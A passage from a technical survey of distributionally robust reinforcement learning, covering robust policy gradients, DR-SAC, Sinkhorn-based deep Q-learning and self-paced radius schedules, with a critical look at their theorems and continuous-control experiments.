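$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}^{*}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_t(X_t,A_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid X_t)\Bigr].$$

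Here $\mathbb{E}^{*}$ is the expectation under the current worst-case laws, and $G_t$ is the robust value of taking an action at step $t$.

When several transition laws are equally worst for a policy, the robust value may have no gradient there. Suppose the adversary can send the system to state $b$ or state $c$, and the policy plays "heads" with probability $\theta$ in both. Heads earns 1 in $b$ and tails earns 1 in $c$, so the robust value is $\min(\theta, 1-\theta)$. It peaks at $\theta=0.5$, where the slope is 1 on the left and −1 on the right. Robust policies often end up at such points, because improving the worst case eventually makes another case equally bad.

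Hafsi and colleagues therefore derive one-sided slopes. As $\theta$ moves in a given direction, the next-step value has an average slope under each of the tied laws, and the slope of the worst-case next value is the smallest of these averages. Their method looks for a direction that improves the value under every law close to the worst, and stops if there is none. In the example, it stops at 0.5.

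#### What converges

They prove that this method never lowers the robust value and that its limit points are stationary, meaning no small change in the parameters improves the value to first order. A stationary point need not be the best policy. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, exact solutions of the adversary's problems and a known nominal law, so it gives no sample size.

For continuous spaces, the paper proves the slope formulas but not convergence. It assumes that the state and action sets are compact, so the adversary's best destination exists and values stay bounded. The formulas also require the slopes of the value functions to vary continuously between nearby states, and the paper gives no simple way to check this for a general model.

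The paper's linear-quadratic experiment has continuous states and uses function approximation, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover it. If the states are unbounded, as they are in standard linear-quadratic control, the compactness condition fails too. Hafsi and colleagues suggest that growth conditions could replace compactness, for example by requiring the transport cost to grow faster with distance than the values do. A squared-distance transport cost and quadratic values grow at the same rate, so whether the worst case is finite depends on $\lambda$, as in the exact solutions of Kim and Yang, where the worst-case cost became infinite if the penalty was too small.

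Convexity also has limited use. The worst-case destination is unique if the next-step value is convex and the transport cost is squared distance. But a controller with quadratic costs maximises a concave value, so uniqueness holds only if $\lambda$ is large enough for the transport cost to outweigh the concavity.

### The guarantees compared

| Approach | Ambiguity set | Access to data | Actions | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
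|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent factors | A ball around each of $d$ shared laws | Records or online interaction | Any number, if the weights are known | Average shortfall falls as $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes and depends on $d$, not the number of states | Every transition mixes the same $d$ laws with known weights |
| Mixtures | Mixtures of $K$ simulators, with the same weights for all actions | Samples from every simulator | Finite | Near-optimal policy from about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, for any discount factor and any spread of the simulators | Very accurate features, mixing, bounded visit ratio $D$, true law close to a mixture on the list |
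| General function class | Divergence ball for each state and action | Online interaction only | Formally finite, but the number isn't in the bound | Regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes | Low robust Bellman-Eluder dimension, exact search for the most optimistic function |
| Wasserstein policy gradient, finite spaces | Wasserstein ball for each state and action | Known nominal law | Finite | Steady improvement, with stationary limit points | Exact solution of the adversary's problems |
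| Wasserstein policy gradient, continuous spaces | Wasserstein ball for each state and action | Known nominal law | Compact set | Formulas for the slope of the robust value, without convergence | Compact state space and stability conditions |

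## How well do deep robust algorithms work in continuous control?

Deep reinforcement learning represents values and policies with neural networks and is the usual approach to controlling robots with continuous joint angles and motor forces. Few guarantees cover the deep robust algorithms that people use in practice, so the evidence for them comes mainly from experiments. In these experiments, researchers train a policy in one simulator, change the simulator, and compare the rewards.

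Early attempts differ in what the adversary may change. In 2019, Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary published a method called distributionally robust reinforcement learning, but *DR-SAC* explains that the method's KL limit applies to deviations from the policy that collected the data, while the dynamics stay fixed. In the same year, Mankowitz and colleagues developed a robust version of MPO, a policy-optimisation algorithm for continuous control, with an ambiguity set simple enough to find the worst case from recorded data. Robust fitted Q-iteration, which Panaganti and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns from a fixed dataset and puts total variation balls around the transition law.

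### How DR-SAC works

DR-SAC adds KL balls to soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a critic to estimate $Q(s,a)$ and an actor to choose actions. SAC also rewards the actor for acting randomly, so the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\bigl[Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\bigr].$$

The actor's action probabilities move towards being proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, the better one's probability is 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.9998 at $\alpha = 0.12$, where the experiments start.

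DR-SAC learns offline, from a fixed dataset. Its robust target requires a dual variable for each state and action, and a network $g(s,a)$ supplies it. The target also requires the average of $e^{-V/g}$ over possible next states, and the KL formula then takes the logarithm of that average. In a continuous space, the dataset contains only one next state for almost every pair. DR-SAC therefore trains a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that turns random numbers into samples resembling its training data, to generate more. Each round of training has four steps:

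1. Improve the VAE on recorded transitions, and generate next states $\tilde s_1, \dots, \tilde s_m$ for each recorded state and action.
2. Adjust $g$ by five gradient steps to raise the average dual objective.
3. Move $Q(s,a)$ towards the robust target
$$r - \gamma\, g(s,a)\Bigl[\log\Bigl(\tfrac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-V(\tilde s_i)/g(s,a)}\Bigr) + \delta\Bigr].$$
4. Update the value network and the actor as in SAC.

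The paper calls the generative model necessary for KL balls, but a second dual variable $t$ would avoid it. The worst-case value also equals

$$\sup_{\lambda>0,\,t}\ \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[\lambda(1-t-\delta) - \lambda e^{-V/\lambda - t}\bigr],$$

which is a plain average over next states. If networks supply both $\lambda$ and $t$, one recorded next state gives an unbiased estimate of this average. The exponential could make such estimates noisy, so the VAE may still work better in practice.

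The dual network saves a lot of time. On the Pendulum task, solving for each dual variable separately took 260 minutes, compared with 4.7 for the network and 1.7 for plain SAC. The two robust versions performed similarly. On LunarLander, robust fitted Q-iteration took 238 minutes and DR-SAC took 36, mainly because robust fitted Q-iteration used 1,000 gradient steps for each update of its dual function.

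### What DR-SAC gains

The experiments cover five standard tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, reaching with a two-jointed arm, and running with a simulated HalfCheetah. Each dataset contains a million transitions from a trained policy that took random actions 30% or 50% of the time. The baselines are SAC and the two versions of fitted Q-iteration, plus two other non-robust algorithms, DDPG and CQL, on some tasks.

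| Task | Change after training | Result for DR-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Length changed by 20% | 35% better than SAC |
| Pendulum | Mass changed by 120% | Over 40% better than SAC |
| Cartpole | Observation noise of 0.2 or 0.3 | Over 75% better than SAC and DDPG |
| LunarLander | Engine power changed by 20% | 240, with every baseline below 180 |
| LunarLander | Engine power cut by 30% | 9.8 times SAC's reward |
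| HalfCheetah | Rear damping changed by up to 50% | Above 6,300, while SAC falls below 5,950 |
| HalfCheetah | Front stiffness changed by 80% | Up to 10% better than SAC |

The factor of 9.8 that the abstract of *DR-SAC* highlights is a poor guide to the typical gain. It is a ratio of LunarLander scores, so it depends on where the scale puts zero. If DR-SAC scored no more after the 30% cut than the 240 it earned after a 20% change, SAC scored at most about 25. Adding 100 points to every score would then reduce the ratio to 2.7 or less without changing either policy. On HalfCheetah, the most complex task, the gains are about 6% to 10%.

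DR-SAC had the highest reward at most, but not all, wind strengths on LunarLander, and robust fitted Q-iteration matched it in some tests. Robust fitted Q-iteration and its non-robust counterpart both performed badly on Pendulum and HalfCheetah even without any change to the simulator, so those two tasks have no working robust baseline. Both algorithms are designed to stay close to the actions in the dataset, many of which were random here.

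The choice of radius also favours DR-SAC. The researchers tried several radii for DR-SAC on each task and kept the most robust one, with the chosen values ranging from 0.2 to 0.75. On three tasks they used the same value for robust fitted Q-iteration, although a KL radius of 0.75 and a total variation radius of 0.75 define quite different sets. The reported curves average 50 episodes, and the paper doesn't report results from repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a 6% gain is due to chance.

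### KL balls around deterministic simulators

At a more basic level, these results are puzzling because the standard Pendulum simulator is deterministic, as is MuJoCo, the physics engine behind Reacher and HalfCheetah. The KL ball therefore contains only the nominal law, so the exact robust policy is the same as the ordinary non-robust policy.

DR-SAC can still behave differently because its KL ball is centered on the VAE's predictions. When the simulator is deterministic, any spread in those predictions is model error. If the values of the generated states follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the worst case in a KL ball of radius $\delta$ is their mean minus $\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$. For Pendulum, where $\delta = 0.5$, DR-SAC therefore subtracts one standard deviation.

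This penalty is largest where the VAE is imprecise or where a small change in the state greatly changes its value. A small Wasserstein ball would similarly penalise values that change steeply, which may be why DR-SAC helps when a pendulum's length changes. But the protection then depends on the VAE's errors, and the chosen radius doesn't describe it. In the Pendulum tests, DR-SAC beat SAC reliably when the VAE had between 5 and 20 latent dimensions, the random inputs that it turns into states. The claim of robustness doesn't extend to the other settings tested, 1 and 50. A useful experiment would add known noise to the simulator and check whether the spread of the VAE's predictions matches it.

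### Deep Q-learning with the Sinkhorn distance

A Wasserstein ball works around a deterministic simulator, but its dual requires the adversary's best destination from every next state. Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, avoid this search by using the Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term to the transport cost:

$$W_\tau(p,q) = \inf_\xi \bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\xi}|x-y| + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, p \times \nu)\bigr\}.$$

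Here $\xi$ is a transport plan from $p$ to $q$, $\nu$ is a distribution that the modeller chooses, and $p\times\nu$ draws the two points independently. With the reward included in $V$, the worst case over a ball of radius $\delta$ is

$$\sup_{\lambda>0}\Bigl\{-\lambda\delta - \lambda\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}\, e^{-(V(y)+\lambda|x-y|)/(\lambda\tau)}\Bigr\}.$$

The algorithm draws candidate destinations from $\nu$ and averages them, giving the most weight to those that are both nearby and bad for the controller. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the average approaches the Wasserstein minimum, provided $\nu$ covers the whole state space.

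The choice of $\nu$ matters in practice. In one example, the nominal distribution is symmetric on $[0, 1]$ and the adversary prefers high values. When $\nu$ puts most of its probability near 0, lowering $\tau$ still doesn't produce the correct worst case, because high values rarely appear among the candidates. The radius also can't be too small. With the entropy term, a distribution has a positive distance from itself, so a ball with a very small radius can be empty.

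The algorithm modifies deep Q-learning (DQN), which trains a network to give one value for each of finitely many actions. It can learn from recorded next states, but it must be able to calculate the reward at every candidate. For continuous actions, Lu and colleagues use the same kind of target in TD3, which has a separate network that chooses the action.

The algorithm finds the best $\lambda$ separately for each recorded transition. This makes the estimated worst case too high on average, much as in robust Q-learning with one sample. Lu and colleagues estimate that the bias was small relative to the robust penalty in their experiment on S&P 500 data. A network that chose $\lambda$ from the state and action alone, like the one in DR-SAC, would avoid this source of bias.

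Their simplest experiment is a game in which the controller sees a number between 0 and 1 and bets that the next one will be higher or lower, or doesn't bet. It wins or loses the difference between the two numbers, with losses multiplied by five. The controller gets five samples from a Beta distribution, fits a distribution to them, and trains on the fitted model. The researchers then test it under the true distribution and repeat the whole procedure 100 times. The table gives the average reward per step, with $\tau = 0.0001$ for the robust versions.

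| Algorithm | Mean of 100 games | Worst 5% of games, at most | Median game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 0.032 | −0.110 | 0.062 |
| Robust, radius 0.05 | 0.031 | −0.076 | 0.051 |
| Robust, radius 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.049 |
| Robust, radius 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.025 |

At a radius of 0.1, the robust version has a higher mean than plain DQN and does far better in bad games, but its median is lower. At 0.2, it is too cautious, and its mean falls below plain DQN's. When wins and losses count equally, the robust version doesn't beat plain DQN at any quantile. Plain DQN is also better under the fitted distribution.

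This small game is a fairer test of robustness than many larger ones because the mismatch comes from estimation error, which the ball is meant to cover. But a radius of 0.1 is often too small. The mean of five samples has a standard error of about 0.106, and the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their means, so the true distribution lies outside the ball in at least about a third of the games. The policy still did well, but the formal lower bound can't explain its success in those games.

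### A radius that grows during training

If the radius is large before the policy has learned anything useful, the robust values can be so low that the controller has little to learn from. It may then settle on a very conservative policy or fail to improve. To avoid this, Satheesh and colleagues start with a small KL radius and increase it as the policy improves.

Their rule uses the dual variable $\lambda$ to measure what robustness costs. As the radius grows, the robust value over the whole future falls at a rate of $\gamma\bar\lambda/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar\lambda$ is the average dual variable over the states and actions that the policy visits under the worst-case law. The next radius is

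$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \kappa\Bigl[2c\,(\delta_{\max}-\delta_t) - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\lambda\Bigr],$$

where $\kappa$ is a step size and $c$ sets the pace. The first term pulls the radius towards its target $\delta_{\max}$, and the second holds it back while robustness is expensive. The radius can stop short of the target for good. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $c = 1$ and a target of 1, a constant $\bar\lambda$ of 0.01 makes it settle at about 0.5.

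Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1% over fixed and hand-designed schedules. They combine the method with PPO, DDPG and SAC, train each version for a million steps on four simulated robots, and repeat each run with five random seeds. The table shows average returns when every physical parameter varies at random by up to 10% or 50%. "Random radius" means that a new radius between 0 and 1 is drawn during training.

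| Robot and algorithm | Physics error | No ball | Fixed radius of 1 | Random radius | Self-paced radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 10% | 1,468 | 1,517 | 1,717 | 2,339 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 50% | 386 | 478 | 448 | 935 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 10% | 1,625 | 477 | 642 | 2,015 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 50% | 611 | 293 | 368 | 636 |
| Hopper, PPO | 10% | 1,083 | 529 | 540 | 1,280 |
| Hopper, PPO | 50% | 416 | 267 | 313 | 474 |
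| Hopper, DDPG | 10% | 675 | 815 | 1,217 | 993 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 50% | 353 | 415 | 629 | 555 |

The fixed radius clearly harms PPO on Walker2d and Hopper, and the self-paced version avoids that harm. But a random radius does better for DDPG on Hopper, and a steadily increasing radius does better for SAC on HalfCheetah when the physics error is 10%.

Higher returns don't always mean greater robustness. When the physics error rises from 10% to 50%, the self-paced PPO policy loses 68% of its return on Walker2d and 63% on Hopper, while plain PPO loses 62% on both. The curriculum seems to have produced better policies in general on these two robots, but it didn't reduce the share of return lost to the larger error. On HalfCheetah, it did reduce the loss, from 74% to 60%.

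These robots are also simulated in MuJoCo, so the exact KL ball again contains only the nominal law, even at a radius of 1, and the correct dual variable is zero. The published algorithm lists no generative model. If it uses a single next state $s'$ in the dual formula, it gets $V(s') - \lambda\delta$, which is also highest at $\lambda = 0$. Any remaining penalty would come from a dual network that hasn't reached the optimum. That penalty grows with the radius, which could explain why a large fixed radius damages training. The curriculum may therefore be controlling an approximation error rather than the performance lost by protecting against other transition laws.

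### What a good test score means

Tests usually change the mass, friction or damping of a simulated robot, and these changes may fall outside the ball used for training. Suppose a robot's next position has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 mm. A change in friction that shifts the mean by 1 mm gives a KL divergence of 0.5, but a shift of 3 mm gives 4.5, well above every radius in these experiments.

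The other common robustness tests have similar problems. Replacing the chosen action with a random one with probability 0.2 changes the transition law by at most 0.2 in total variation, so a total variation ball of that radius covers this change, but a KL ball around a deterministic simulator does not. Ambiguity sets over transitions do not cover observation noise.

A good score after such a change shows that the policy can cope with that change, but it doesn't verify the worst-case guarantee, because the adversary might have picked a different law. A test inside the ball can only refute the guarantee, which happens if the average return falls below the guaranteed lower bound. The DR-SAC experiments don't test the bound in this way, because they don't compare the critic's predicted worst case with the returns after the change.

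In robotics, the obvious alternative to an ambiguity set is domain randomization. Satheesh and colleagues include a baseline with that name, but it randomises the radius rather than the physics. DR-SAC's baselines don't randomise the physics either, which is reasonable for a method that learns from a fixed dataset. These results therefore can't show whether a KL ball protects a robot better than varying its mass during training.

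A stronger test would give plain, randomised and robust training the same number of simulator steps, and tune all three on changes not used in the final test. It would evaluate each policy on a grid of masses and friction values, and report both the lowest average return at any point on the grid and the average over the whole grid.

### Where the algorithms depart from their theorems

| Algorithm | What the theorem covers | What the experiments use |
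|---|---|---|
| DR-SAC | Exact updates with finitely many actions and a known nominal law, which converge to the best robust policy | Continuous actions, neural networks, a VAE and an approximate dual function |
| Robust DQN | Exact updates, or approximate ones whose error is small for every state and action | Neural networks, sampled candidates and a separate $\lambda$ for each transition |
| Robust TD3 | Exact or nearly exact updates that use the best next action, a grid of actions or an entropy-based average | The value of the current policy's action, with both networks still learning |
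| Self-paced radius | A point where small policy changes barely help at the target radius, up to a fixed error, if the objective is smooth | An approximate dual variable, averaged over recorded visits instead of worst-case ones |

Lu and colleagues state that their bounds don't establish the accuracy of robust DQN. If every update had an error of at most 0.01, a discount factor of 0.9 would eventually bring the values to within 0.1 of the correct ones, but the resulting policy's value could still be up to 2 below the optimum. The training procedure doesn't ensure errors this small everywhere. Their algorithm also skips transitions for which the sampled dual problem has no finite solution, which could bias the result if bad outcomes cause most of these failures.

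*DR-SAC* also gives a bound on the loss from an inaccurate transition model. The bound assumes that the learned and true transition distributions allow exactly the same next states, an assumption that fails if a VAE spreads its predictions around a deterministic outcome. With rewards up to 1 and the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, the bound also contains an exponential factor of at least $e^{200}$, or more than $10^{86}$.
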